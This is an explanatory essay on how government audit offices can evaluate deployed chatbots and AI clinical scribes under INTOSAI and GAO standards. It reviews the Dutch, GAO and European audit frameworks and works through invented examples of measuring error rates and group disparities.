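# How public-sector auditors can evaluate deployed language model systems

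## What audit offices do, and what is different about auditing a language model

An audit office is a public body that audits government and is independent of the departments it examines. National audit institutions are the best known. State and provincial auditors do the same work at lower levels of government, and in the United States inspectors general do it from inside federal agencies. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing* (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025) describes the national institutions' control as external, meaning that they are separate from the body they audit and send their results to the legislature, which uses them to hold the government to account. In Spain, France and Morocco, the national institution also has a court's power to recover misused money, but most offices rely on publishing their findings.

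Governments have recently begun using chatbots to answer citizens' questions and software to draft doctors' notes in public clinics, which gives audit offices something new to examine. Many of these systems use a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to write.

Two sets of professional rules matter most here. INTOSAI, the world association of national audit institutions, issues standards that its members can adopt or use as a base for their own. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, publishes the Yellow Book. The law requires federal inspectors general to follow it, and many other auditors, including some abroad, use it voluntarily. The current edition, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025.

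### How a performance audit runs

INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) distinguishes three types of audit. Financial audits check the accounts, compliance audits check whether a body followed the rules, and performance audits assess whether a programme works well and is well managed. A chatbot that misinforms claimants will barely show in the accounts, so a performance audit is the natural way to examine one.

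A performance audit starts with an objective, usually phrased as a question, such as whether the chatbot gives claimants correct information. The auditor then picks an approach or combines several. INTOSAI's *Performance Audit Standard* (2019) describes a system-oriented approach, which examines whether management arrangements function properly, a result-oriented approach, which examines whether the service delivers what it should, and a problem-oriented approach, which traces the causes of a known failure. The choice matters a lot with language models, because a system-oriented audit can conclude that a department's testing policy is good without any auditor having put a question to the chatbot.

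The auditor next chooses the audit criteria, the stated requirements against which to judge the findings. They can come from laws, contracts, the department's own targets or good practice elsewhere. The auditor has to discuss them with the audited body but makes the final choice. Where a law or policy prescribes the criteria, GAO presumes they are suitable unless there is evidence otherwise. An auditor can therefore defend an application deadline fixed in law much more easily than a criterion such as "the note should be clinically adequate".

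The auditor collects evidence and turns it into findings. GAO's *Requirements*, the online text of its rules on evidence, divides a finding into criteria, condition, cause and effect. In an audit of a benefits chatbot, the criterion might be that the law allows 30 days to apply, and the condition that the chatbot said 60 days in a fifth of the auditors' tests. The cause might be that nobody had removed a superseded page from its source material, and the effect that claimants who trusted the answer could lose a month's benefit. An audit meant only to describe a service's current state can stop at the condition.

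Before publication, the audited body can comment on the draft report, and under INTOSAI's performance audit standard the auditor must record the reasons for accepting or rejecting each comment. This helps catch mistakes in a technical audit, since officials may be able to show that an answer the auditor marked wrong was right. The report then goes to the legislature and the public. Later, the audit office follows up to check whether the recommendations were carried out and worked. INTOSAI wants the follow-up to cover whether the underlying problem has gone away, which for a chatbot would mean testing it again.

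An audit office can audit a chatbot whose owners have never measured its accuracy, because in a performance audit the auditor does the measuring. In a financial audit, by contrast, the department presents figures and the auditor checks them. GAO does not require management to have asserted anything before a performance audit. INTOSAI treats a lack of reliable information as a possible reason to choose a topic, and under the American rules missing evidence can itself become a finding.

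### What counts as enough evidence

Both sets of standards call for evidence that is sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, which must be enough to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. Appropriateness is its quality, which depends on relevance, validity and reliability. Relevant evidence bears logically on the audit question. Valid evidence represents what it is meant to represent, so a satisfaction score is valid evidence of how users felt but poor evidence of whether they got the right answer. Reliable evidence stays consistent when someone repeats the measurement or checks it against other sources. GAO adds that a large volume of evidence does not make up for weakness in any of these three qualities, which matters when a supplier provides a million rows of usage data.

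The American rules also rank evidence by reliability, though the ranking alone never settles a case. Evidence that auditors examine or observe directly is generally more reliable than second-hand evidence, and evidence from a knowledgeable, unbiased outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from management or anyone else with a direct interest. A supplier's own accuracy figure is second-hand and comes from an interested party, so it is weak on both counts. Auditors may still use such a figure, but if officials provide it, the auditors should find out what those officials did to check it.

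INTOSAI distinguishes two levels of assurance and rules out absolute certainty. Reasonable assurance is high, and the auditor states the conclusion positively, for example that the chatbot's answers comply with the criteria in all material respects. Limited assurance rests on less work, and the auditor states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the answers do not comply. In many performance audits, the auditors state neither level. They earn the reader's confidence by showing how the criteria and findings lead to the conclusion, and INTOSAI acknowledges in its standard for performance audits that the evidence in them is ["more persuasive than conclusive"].

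The American standard, GAO's Yellow Book, has changed its wording on this point. In an earlier edition, *Chapter 7* described performance audits as providing reasonable assurance that their evidence was sufficient and appropriate. The 2024 edition requires evidence that provides a "reasonable basis" for findings and conclusions. It keeps the older phrase for audits that describe the current condition of a programme, where GAO expects reasonable assurance that the description is accurate and leaves out nothing significant. "The chatbot answers deadline questions correctly" is arguably such a description. An audit office would need a good deal of testing to support that statement, but far less evidence to report that the department never tested deadline questions.

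Under GAO's *Report Content*, auditors should relate the errors they found to the number of cases they examined, and should limit their conclusions if the results cannot be projected to all cases. For example, if auditors write ten questions themselves and a chatbot gets four wrong, they can report those facts but cannot conclude that the chatbot misleads 40% of claimants.

### A chatbot and an AI scribe, step by step

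Two quite different kinds of software can run the same text box on a government website. One is a scripted chatbot, which replies with answers that staff wrote in advance. It compares the question with a list of topics, by keyword or with a trained classifier, and displays the text stored under the closest match. It can match the wrong topic, and the stored text can be out of date, but an auditor can print every possible answer and check each one against the law.

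A generative chatbot composes its replies with a language model. The department or its supplier first splits official pages into passages and loads them into a search index. When a question arrives, the software retrieves the passages that seem closest to it and gives them to the model, along with the question and some standing instructions, such as to answer only from those passages. The model then writes the reply a fragment of a word at a time, typically picking each fragment at random from the likely continuations, with likelier ones favoured. Nobody reads the reply before the citizen does. If it is wrong, an outsider cannot tell from the reply alone whether the page was out of date, the search fetched the rules for a different benefit, or the model misstated a correct passage.

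An AI scribe is software that records a consultation and uses a language model to draft the clinical note. Speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript, which the model condenses into a draft under headings such as history, examination and plan. The clinician is supposed to read, correct and sign the draft. The signed note then enters the patient's record, where the next doctor will rely on it. One appointment can leave behind audio, a transcript, a draft and a signed note, and an error can begin at any step from one to the next. If speech recognition transcribes "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty milligrams", the draft will contain the wrong dose even if the model summarises the transcript accurately.

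A hallucination is content in an output that its source material does not support, such as a normal chest examination recorded in a note when nobody examined the chest. An omission is a relevant fact in the source material that the output leaves out, such as an allergy the patient mentioned. Omissions are harder to spot because a fluent note shows no sign that anything is missing, so the reader has to go back to the recording to find them. Some errors are neither hallucinations nor omissions, such as when a chatbot accurately repeats an outdated page and gives a claimant the wrong date.

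### Where language models strain the rules

A language model can give different answers to the same question. Operators can reduce the randomness, but a slight change of wording or a different retrieved passage may still change the reply. This makes the reliability requirement harder to meet, because INTOSAI looks for corroboration from other sources or for evidence that yields the same findings on repeated testing. A wrong answer captured in a screenshot may never appear again, but an auditor can hope to reproduce the rate of wrong answers. If a chatbot gives the wrong deadline one time in ten, an auditor who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the error. An auditor who asks ten times still has a 35% chance of missing it (0.9^10), assuming each reply is independent of the others.

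The supplier can also change the model without notice. Performance audits take months, so the system the auditors tested may no longer be in use when the legislature reads the report. Besides the period it covers, which any audit report has to state, the report therefore needs to give the model version and test dates. Model changes also weaken the evidence that controls provide. GAO assesses a control's design and implementation separately from its operating effectiveness, meaning whether staff applied it consistently and at the relevant times. A careful accuracy test before launch may pass on design and implementation, but it is hard to call it effective if the supplier has since replaced the model twice and nobody has repeated the test.

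The form of the output also differs. A payment either matches the invoice or doesn't, but a chatbot can phrase a correct answer in many ways, and it can give the right deadline while leaving out the exception that applies to the person asking. INTOSAI requires subject matter that auditors can measure consistently against the criteria. With free text, that consistency has to come from the marking, so someone must decide beforehand what a correct reply has to contain, and two markers working separately should mostly agree.

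Finally, a human may correct an AI scribe's output before it takes effect, whereas the public chatbot usually has no such check. The auditor must then decide whether to examine the scribe's drafts or the signed notes. Suppose 8 drafts in 100 contain a serious error and clinicians catch three quarters of those, leaving 2 signed notes in 100 wrong. Auditing only the drafts would overstate the damage to patient records, but auditing only the signed notes would hide how much depends on tired doctors reading carefully at the end of a clinic. Auditors would call the clinician's review a control, and they can test it by comparing drafts with signed notes if the drafts were kept.

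### Five kinds of evidence and one deadline

An invented case shows what an office can learn from each source. A department runs a generative chatbot for a housing benefit. People who lose their job have 30 days to apply, or 90 if they were in hospital during those 30 days. The auditors want to know whether the chatbot gives the right deadline.

Documents and interviews are the easiest place to begin. The auditors read the contract, the testing policy and the launch approval, and they talk to the officials in charge. They learn that each quarter staff review every page that contains a deadline. They also learn that the contract lets the supplier replace the model without telling the department, which testing would not have revealed. But they cannot tell from the files what claimants read on their screens.

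The department also has results from tests run by others. Before launch, the supplier put 400 questions to the chatbot and reported that it answered 94% correctly. The auditors can accept that figure or use re-performance, which means repeating a check the audited body has already made and comparing the results. In the test file they find eleven questions about deadlines, none of which mentions a hospital. They mark those eleven answers again and disagree with the supplier on two. The supplier may have reported the 94% in good faith, but it is almost no evidence of how well the chatbot handles the hospital rule. Ontario's auditor general re-examined tests of this kind for AI scribes.

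Auditors can also question the system themselves, as Canada's federal auditor did with the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot. For example, they might ask about the ordinary deadline for a claim 40 times in varied wording and get 39 correct replies. They might then ask 40 more times, adding a hospital stay, and find that 22 replies wrongly give the deadline as 30 days. This is direct evidence of a harmful fault, because a claimant on day 40 who reads that answer may abandon a valid claim. The test doesn't show how often real claimants mention a hospital stay.

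Samples of real use can fill that gap. The auditors draw 500 conversations at random from a year's 60,000 and find two in which someone mentioned a hospital stay and got the wrong deadline. That rate implies about 240 such conversations a year, though with only two cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 860. The auditors can also see in the logs how people really ask. In one of the two conversations, the person had mentioned the hospital three messages earlier, which no auditor had thought to try. GAO prefers statistical sampling when the sample must represent the whole, and accepts a targeted selection when auditors have isolated a risk factor. Here the auditors could do both by also searching the remaining conversations for "hospital".

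Standing monitoring data are figures that the department or supplier collects continuously, such as user ratings, transfers to human staff and scores from a nightly automatic test. The nightly test might show that accuracy on deadlines fell from 97% to 88% on the day the supplier switched models, which auditors who arrived three months later could hardly have discovered themselves. User ratings might not change, because a claimant who is told she has 90 days when she has 30 has no reason to complain until her application is refused.

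## The frameworks that audit institutions have issued

The general standards leave auditors to decide what counts as good evidence for a particular technology. For AI, audit institutions have issued three main sets of guidance: a white paper by five European institutions (2020), a framework from the Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) and another from GAO (2021). All three predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and they suit software that sorts or scores cases, such as a program that picks benefit applications for a manual check. They help chatbot auditors a good deal with contracts, responsibilities and monitoring, but very little with deciding whether a paragraph of text is wrong.

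### The five-country white paper

According to *Auditores de algoritmos* (Benítez Palma, 2021), the audit institutions of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published *Auditing machine learning algorithms* on 14 October 2020. It covers machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Germany's federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, says in *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* that the 2020 paper draws on audits of ordinary software projects, pilot audits of machine learning, and research. The 2020 paper's main practical product is an audit catalogue, which sets out risks, audit topics and ways of testing. An accompanying tool turns the catalogue into a questionnaire for a particular audit.

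The risks in the catalogue also arise when departments buy other software. The UK's National Audit Office (NAO) warns that developers may focus on a numerical score and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness, that the officials who own a service may never tell the developers what they need, and that a department may take on a supplier's model without knowing how to maintain it. All of this can happen with a chatbot. In the earlier housing benefit example, the supplier's 94% was a numerical score of this kind, and nobody who knew the hospital rule had helped to write the test questions.

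Jan Roar Beckstrom, chief data scientist at the Norwegian audit office's innovation lab, writes in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* that much of the work resembles any audit of project management. Auditors ask whether the agency had a clear goal and whether anyone can maintain the model after the consultants leave. They then examine the data and how the model was developed. Good documentation should let an auditor with enough technical knowledge repeat that process, and auditors can train other models on the same task to see whether the agency's choice of model was sensible.

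Beckstrom warns that if developers test a model on the same data they used to build it, the results will look better than the model's performance on new cases. This warning applies almost unchanged to language models. A chatbot supplier can make the same mistake without training a model. Suppose its staff run 400 test questions, rewrite the chatbot's standing instructions to fix the failures, and repeat this until 94% of the answers are right. The 94% then partly measures how well the instructions fit those 400 questions. An auditor should therefore ask whether the supplier set aside some questions for a final test.

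The institutions differ somewhat on how much technical skill auditors need. Beckstrom thinks they don't necessarily need highly specialised knowledge if the agency has ample documentation and staff who understand the model. The NAO wants auditors to understand common coding languages and the basics of cloud services. The AI Standards Hub's catalogue entry for *Auditing machine learning algorithms* describes the paper's intended readers as auditors with some knowledge of quantitative methods. The skill required probably depends on the test, since reading a project file takes far less than retraining a model.

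### The Dutch framework and nine government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, one of the five, later published its own framework with *Understanding algorithms* (January 2021). The framework covers simple rule-based programs as well as machine learning. Its five areas are governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, IT general controls, and ethics. IT general controls are the ordinary safeguards around any computer system, such as access rights and backups.

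*Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, by Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues, describes how the court built its framework. The team could borrow from existing rules and frameworks for privacy and IT controls. "Model and data" was the hardest part because it covered most of what was technically new. For ethics, they started from the European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI and tied each principle to a concrete risk elsewhere in the framework, because they thought people too often discussed ethics only in theory. They then tried the framework on three algorithms in use, ranging from decision trees to neural networks for facial recognition.

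In the trial, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that ministries that had outsourced an algorithm assumed the supplier was in control and met the relevant standards, but it found no proof of this. The responsible minister had no information on the algorithm's quality and referred the auditors to the supplier. A department that rents a language model from a large American company could easily give the same answer.

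The first full audit, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), followed in May 2022 and covered algorithms in current use, one from each of nine organisations. The auditors chose them by their impact on citizens and businesses and the risk of irresponsible use, and also sought a range of policy areas and types of algorithm. None was a language model. Three met all the basic requirements, which the court named in its announcement, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

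| Organisation | What the algorithm did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Decided whether someone was medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matched traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checked the regularity of benefit payments | Met all requirements |
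| Police | Forecast where and when incidents were likely | Failed on several counts, including no check for bias |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checked whether a foreign national had already registered | Failed on several counts, including no agreement with the outside developer on who was responsible for what |
| National Office for Identity Data | Assessed the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several counts, including no such agreement and no way to verify the algorithm's judgements independently |
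| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helped decide which businesses got COVID-19 support | Weak IT general controls |
| Benefits department of the Tax and Customs Administration | Helped award housing benefit | Weak IT general controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assessed state pension applications | Weak IT general controls |

The most common failure, which had nothing to do with AI, was that six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The passport finding is closer to the situation with chatbots. The auditors reported that the office using the algorithm could not check whether it assessed photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination, but they did not report that its assessments were wrong. An auditor could make the same finding about a department that has never measured its chatbot's accuracy, without asking the chatbot any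 questions.

In *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, two of the court's auditors, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, explain how they reach such verdicts. The team uses interviews and documents from the audited body to rate every control in the framework as effective, partly effective or ineffective. It then classifies the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control initially means high risk, but the context or other safeguards can lower the rating. Finally, the team decides whether the use of the algorithm complies with the framework and, if it doesn't, whether to record a shortcoming against the minister.

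Like any review of controls and documents, this procedure can give a good rating to a chatbot that misleads claimants. It can also fail a small agency whose paperwork is poor but whose chatbot gets nearly everything right. The court can reasonably reply that undocumented systems tend to go wrong eventually, and its auditors found that governance problems usually turned up again in the other areas.

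The audits seem to have changed behaviour, at least by the auditors' own account. The state secretary for digitisation acted immediately in 2022, although the court found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen write that organisations greatly improved their privacy documentation afterwards, and the court has included AI in its annual audits ever since. The court also pointed out that removing an algorithm has drawbacks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, officials had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

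By 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit was looking at AI across central government. For its survey *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. They had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these systems, and only 5% of the systems appeared in the public algorithm register. The court relied on what the organisations reported and did not test the systems' outputs. The survey can still help an audit office choose its next topic, partly because it shows that a public register can be a very incomplete list of the systems that exist.

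The court revised its framework in 2024 and kept the five areas, with ethics linked to the other four. Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, call it a very detailed guide but criticise it for not dealing with the effect of AI on human rights in general, and for putting bias into the same broad area as other questions about models and data. They would prefer separate areas for bias and fairness and for robustness and safety. Their second criticism matters for chatbots, because a single rating for "model and data" could hide the difference between a chatbot that is wrong at random and one that is mostly wrong for people who write poorly.

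### GAO's framework

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is a framework for federal agencies and the auditors who examine them. GAO wrote it after a forum of experts and interviews that included officials from inspectors general. It contains 31 key practices under four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each practice comes with questions and audit procedures. In nearly all the procedures, the auditor collects certain records, then reviews them, then interviews the people responsible.

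In one procedure, GAO tells auditors to assess a system's components by running test cases through the models and measuring reproducibility, accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that the model was right to flag, and recall is the share of cases it should have flagged that it did flag. For the system as a whole, however, auditors review the agency's own test records and ask technical staff whether the tests were sufficient.

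For a chatbot, it would make more sense to reverse this order and run the test cases through the assembled system first, because that is the only thing claimants use. Tests of the components (the model, the search index and the standing instructions) are then useful for finding the cause of a failure. The model may summarise every passage correctly and the search may usually find the right page, yet the two together can fail on the hospital rule because the search returns the page on ordinary deadlines and the model cannot detect that something is missing.

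GAO's framework also assumes that auditors have a lot of access. It lists the models themselves, software code, operating parameters, samples of the training data and a description of the training method among the things to collect, though it acknowledges that suppliers may keep these secret. A department that rents a language model usually has none of these to hand over. It should have the standing instructions, the source pages, the search settings, the dates of model changes and the stored conversations. An auditor can learn more about wrong deadlines from these records than from the model's parameters.

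Several of GAO's practices need little adaptation. Agencies should decide in advance how much drift they will accept, meaning how far the incoming data or the relationship between inputs and outputs can change before someone has to act. For a chatbot, the department could ask it a fixed set of questions every week and after each model change, and investigate if accuracy fell by more than two percentage points. GAO also wants how often agencies monitor a system to depend on how much damage a wrong output can do, so answers about benefit deadlines would be checked much more often than answers about office opening hours. To evaluate human supervision, auditors should collect assessments of how work is divided between people and the system. In a clinic, these would include how many minutes doctors have to check an AI scribe's draft.

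A footnote also reports that one participant in GAO's forum doubted that existing tests could give enough confidence to support strong requirements for robustness. Where they can't, an agency might rely less on the AI, supervise it closely or redesign the system so that it is easier to test. For example, a department could redesign its chatbot to display a stored, approved sentence whenever someone asks about a deadline. The auditor could then check that sentence against the law, and would need test questions only to see whether it appears when it should.

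### The three frameworks side by side

| | Five-country white paper | Netherlands Court of Audit framework | GAO framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued | 2020 | 2021, revised 2024 | 2021 |
| Written for | Machine learning in public administration | Rule-based programs and machine learning | AI systems in federal agencies and other bodies |
| Audit areas | Project management and governance, data, model development, fairness | Governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, IT general controls, ethics | Governance, data, performance, monitoring |
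| Tests | Review of documentation, reproduction of the model, comparison with other models, comparison of groups | Rating of each control from documents and interviews | Review of records and interviews, plus test cases run through component models |
| Access presumed | Documented code, development data, staff who understand the model | Documents and officials, including evidence from suppliers | Models, code, parameters, training data, test results, change records |
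| Use for free text | Warning against testing on development data; group comparison after adaptation | Controls on suppliers, access and monitoring | Limits on drift, human supervision, test cases once someone has defined an error |

An audit office could easily combine these frameworks. The Dutch framework is the most practical for a first look at who controls a system, because it has been used in a full audit and depends least on technical access. GAO's is the best starting point for questions about performance. The white paper is most useful when the office has its own data scientists and the agency built its own model, but agencies seldom build their own language models.

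### What has come since

Most of the newer work from international bodies concerns auditors' own use of AI. The INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), which helps audit institutions build their capacity, distinguishes this from auditing the AI that governments use and wants institutions to do both (*AI and Tech in Audit Challenge 2026 Announcement*, 2026). Readers searching for guidance can easily confuse the two, because a document with a title like "AI in public audit" is usually about auditors' own use.

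INTOSAI's 25th congress discussed AI as a technique for auditors, according to Du's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing*. *Applications in developing and maintaining expertise within SAIs*, by the INTOSAI working group WGISTA, likewise surveys technologies that may help audit offices do their work. France's Cour des comptes has written two guides on generative AI. *Two guides on generative artificial intelligence*, from the State Audit Office of Croatia, describes one as an introduction for audit professionals and the other as a study of uses throughout the audit cycle. INTOSAI's working group on IT audit has put cybersecurity and remote audits first in its plan for 2026 to 2028, according to Daily Excelsior's *INTOSAI adopts cybersecurity, remote audits work plan for 2026-28*.

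SAI Israel (2026), which coordinated the project, announced in March 2026 that 12 institutions in EUROSAI, INTOSAI's European regional body, had finished a parallel audit of AI. They examined how well governments had prepared for AI, including their legal and ethical preparedness. This is a sensible subject for 12 countries at very different stages, and countries are easier to compare on whether a policy exists. But an audit of preparedness can't show citizens whether a particular chatbot's answers are right.

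In the United States, the 2021 framework remains current. In 2025, when GAO testified to Congress about AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs, it discussed generative AI and offered its existing key practices to agencies considering AI. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) also draws on the framework, but covers how GAO itself will use AI. Staff must review AI-generated content before it informs an audit, ground it in source material that others can verify, and disclose it. GAO also plans to extend its routine data reliability checks to AI-generated data.

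Those rules for GAO's own staff suit free text better than most of the 2021 framework. They are easy to apply to an AI scribe. The doctor should review the draft, the recording should support each statement in it, and the patient should know that software wrote it. GAO says it will hold itself to the same standards as the agencies it audits, so an auditor would have some basis for proposing these rules as criteria. Requiring support from the recording essentially prohibits hallucinations but would not address omissions, because the recording can support every word of a note that leaves out an allergy.

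### Adapting a classifier test to a chatbot

Auditors who want to measure a chatbot's errors will have to adapt a test themselves. A good candidate is comparing error rates between groups, which GAO's framework includes with a reference to the five-country paper. This comparison is useful for any kind of system because a low overall error rate can hide errors that fall mostly on one group.

The test is simple for a classifier, a program that puts each case into one of a few categories. Suppose a program selects housing benefit applications for a fraud check, and officials later investigate every application in full. The program had flagged 50 of the 1,000 honest applicants born in the country and 48 of the 400 born abroad. Its false positive rates, the shares of honest applicants it flagged, are 5% and 12%. An auditor can calculate them from a spreadsheet with columns for the applicant's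 group, the program's decision and the result of the investigation.

For a generative chatbot, all three columns are missing, because the department often doesn't know who the user is, the chatbot replies with a paragraph instead of a yes or no, and nobody has recorded what the reply should have contained.

Auditors can fill the first column by writing the questions themselves. They might describe 100 claimants' situations and put each one to the chatbot twice, once in standard prose and once as someone still learning the language might write it. Both versions contain the same facts, so the right answer is the same. The fraud data lacks this advantage, because the two groups of applicants may have differed in more than their place of birth. Auditors may be bad at imitating learners, so they should base the wording on real messages if they can get them.

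Next they need a unit of error, meaning what they count as one mistake. Suppose the chatbot makes 12 false statements in 100 replies to standard questions and 12 in 100 replies to learners, never more than one per reply. The replies to standard questions contain six statements on average, and those to learners contain three. The error rate per reply is 12% for both groups, but the rate per statement is 2% for standard questions (12 out of 600) and 4% for learners (12 out of 300). Depending on the unit, the same replies show either no gap or a twofold gap, so an auditor who chose the unit after seeing the results could report whichever seemed more interesting.

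Here it is better to count errors by reply than by statement, because a claimant who reads one wrong deadline may miss the real one, no matter how many true statements surround it. Counting by reply also captures omissions. If the chatbot leaves out the hospital exception, the reply can be wrong even though it contains no false statement.

The reference answer is the content that the auditors define as correct before they see any replies. For a claimant who spent time in hospital during the first 30 days, it might require the reply to give the deadline as 90 days. The auditors also have to decide in advance how to score replies in which the chatbot declines to answer. Suppose it refers 5 of the standard writers and 25 of the learners to a telephone line. If the auditors count these replies as correct, the chatbot may appear to treat both groups equally even though the learners get much less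 help. It is better to report referrals separately.

Finally, someone has to compare each reply with the reference answer. This marker can be a person or another program, and either will make mistakes. If *p* is the true share of wrong replies, *m* the share of wrong replies that the marker misses and *f* the share of correct replies that the marker wrongly fails, then the error rate the auditors observe is

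*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time for both groups, and the marker misses a tenth of the wrong replies in each. The marker also wrongly fails 2% of the correct replies to standard questions but 8% of those to learners, perhaps because the chatbot answers learners in simplified language that the marker scores as incomplete. The auditors will then measure error rates of 10.8% and 16.2%. The marker alone has produced this gap of more than five percentage points, and an audit office that published it would wrongly accuse the department of unequal treatment.

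To guard against this, the auditors can show the marker only the reply and the reference answer, not the original question. They can also have a second person independently mark some of each group's replies, then compare how often the two markers disagree in each group. Once they trust the marking, they have their three columns and can calculate the rates as they would for the fraud program. The same additions would work for an AI scribe. The groups might be patients with different accents, and the unit might be a medically relevant fact. The marker could be a clinician, with a list of such facts taken from the recording as the reference answer.

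### Whether audit offices are ready

Two academic articles from 2025 conclude that audit institutions still have to adapt, though neither measures how much they have adapted so far. Brand and colleagues argue that the institutions developed their current standards and practices without AI in mind, and that language models need their own guidelines. They also cite a 2024 OECD and UNESCO toolkit, which found that no G7 country had adopted guidelines or regulations for AI audits. This finding is hard to reconcile with GAO's framework unless "adopted" means made binding, since GAO's practices are voluntary guidance for agencies and auditors.

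They propose their own audit framework, which covers the whole life of a system and treats generative AI separately. They would also like developers to use it as a design guide, so that auditing does more than identify problems afterwards. This could well prevent mistakes, and the Netherlands Court of Audit has likewise invited the government to build new algorithms around the court's framework. Publishing criteria in advance doesn't threaten auditors' independence, but an office that advises a department on its chatbot may later have to judge a design it helped to choose.

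Genaro-Moya and colleagues concentrate on people and technology. They report that fewer than 1% of AI-focused graduates in the United States chose jobs in government, and that the Internal Revenue Service had to rely on temporary staff for its data science. Both facts concern government in general, so they only suggest how hard recruitment might be for an audit office. They describe their study, which is based on published documents, as conceptual and exploratory. A survey asking 50 audit offices how many of their staff have ever tested an AI system could provide more information.

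In its *Relevant SAIs Operational Plan 2026* (2025), IDI promises professional education for auditors in technology and AI, and a shared collection of guidance, tools and question banks. A question bank for chatbots would save small audit offices a lot of work, although each country would have to write its own reference answers because laws differ.

The shortage of AI specialists may also matter less for auditing chatbots than these articles suggest. An office needs people who could earn far more elsewhere to retrain a fraud model or read its code, but for the deadline test above it needs someone who knows benefit law, two careful markers and a statistician. Many audit offices already employ such people or can hire them for a few weeks. The Dutch auditors found that no single specialist saw the whole of an algorithm, and their main advice to other offices was to start auditing AI now. Benítez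 Palma also urged haste in 2021, arguing that campaign groups such as AlgorithmWatch would examine these systems if public auditors didn't. He thought such groups were already better prepared for it than many government agencies.

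## Audits built on documents, interviews and usage records

The Dutch auditors judged nine algorithms mostly from files and interviews, and American and Australian auditors have since taken a similar approach to language models that write text for doctors and civil servants. They reported which controls were missing, but not how often the tools were wrong.

### Five checks an auditor can make on paper

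The auditor first checks whether the tool is in the department's AI inventory, then which risk class officials gave it and why. Next, the auditor asks for the results of any tests before release and the records of monitoring since. Finally, the auditor checks where staff would report a harmful error, and whether anyone reading their reports could tell that AI had contributed to the error.

A failure at an early check tends to cause failures at later ones. Officials can't assess the risk of software they don't know they have, and if they classify a risky tool as harmless, their own rules may not require anyone to test it. An auditor who finds a tool with no test results should therefore look at how officials classified its risk before blaming the team that released it.

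Auditors should not rely on the department's word alone for any of these checks. They can compare the inventory with contracts and software licences, and should ask for dated test results as well as the policy that requires the tests. Usage records, such as the number of conversations per day, help show whether a tool that officials describe as a small trial is now widely used.

### The American rules on high-impact AI

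For American federal agencies, many of the criteria for these checks come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB sets management rules for federal agencies on the president's behalf. The memorandum requires agencies to keep an inventory of their uses of AI and to take special precautions with those that are "high-impact". A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights, their access to public services, or their health and safety, among other things. Human oversight doesn't automatically exempt a use, so an agency can't rule out high impact just because a doctor signs every note.

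OMB presumes that AI used for certain purposes, including patient diagnosis, is high-impact. An official who decides that a particular use for one of these purposes isn't high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must normally publish a summary of the decision. The auditor can ask for the written notice and report a finding if it doesn't exist.

For each high-impact use, the agency must test the AI before release, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. It must also offer a review or appeal, where appropriate, to people affected by the AI's decisions, and give users and the public a way to comment. An agency without access to the underlying code, model or data must test another way, such as by querying the service and observing its outputs, so a department that rents its language model can't tell an auditor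 that testing was impossible.

Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from these requirements if the chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement after a written risk assessment. Otherwise, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the required practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply.

### Clinical notes from general chat tools

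The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a health system for US military veterans. It lets staff use two general-purpose chat tools with patient information: VA GPT, which the department created, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician can paste in the transcript of a visit, add a prompt (an instruction to the model) and receive a draft note. The department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) examined this practice in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, published in June 2026.

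The inspectors reviewed policies, internal messages and minutes, and interviewed leaders in health care and IT. They did not test either tool's accuracy. They followed the inspection standards of the federal inspectors general, which are separate from the Yellow Book.

VA had no means of measuring how widely clinicians used the tools, so the inspectors looked for indirect signs. On one internal forum about VA GPT, they counted 10,997 active users and 1,303 posts and replies in 90 days. Two employees had also built an application in which staff shared their prompts. The inspectors classed 79 of its 135 prompts as clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summarising and 6 for other purposes.

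The 59% figure doesn't measure how much of the tools' use was clinical, because it counts prompts that people chose to share, and some of these might be used far more often than others. The prompts are good evidence that staff were writing clinical notes with the tools and showing each other how, which is enough to support the inspectors' argument. VA could not call this use unauthorised, because it gave presentations on using generative AI in health care and drafted instructions for clinical documentation with VA GPT.

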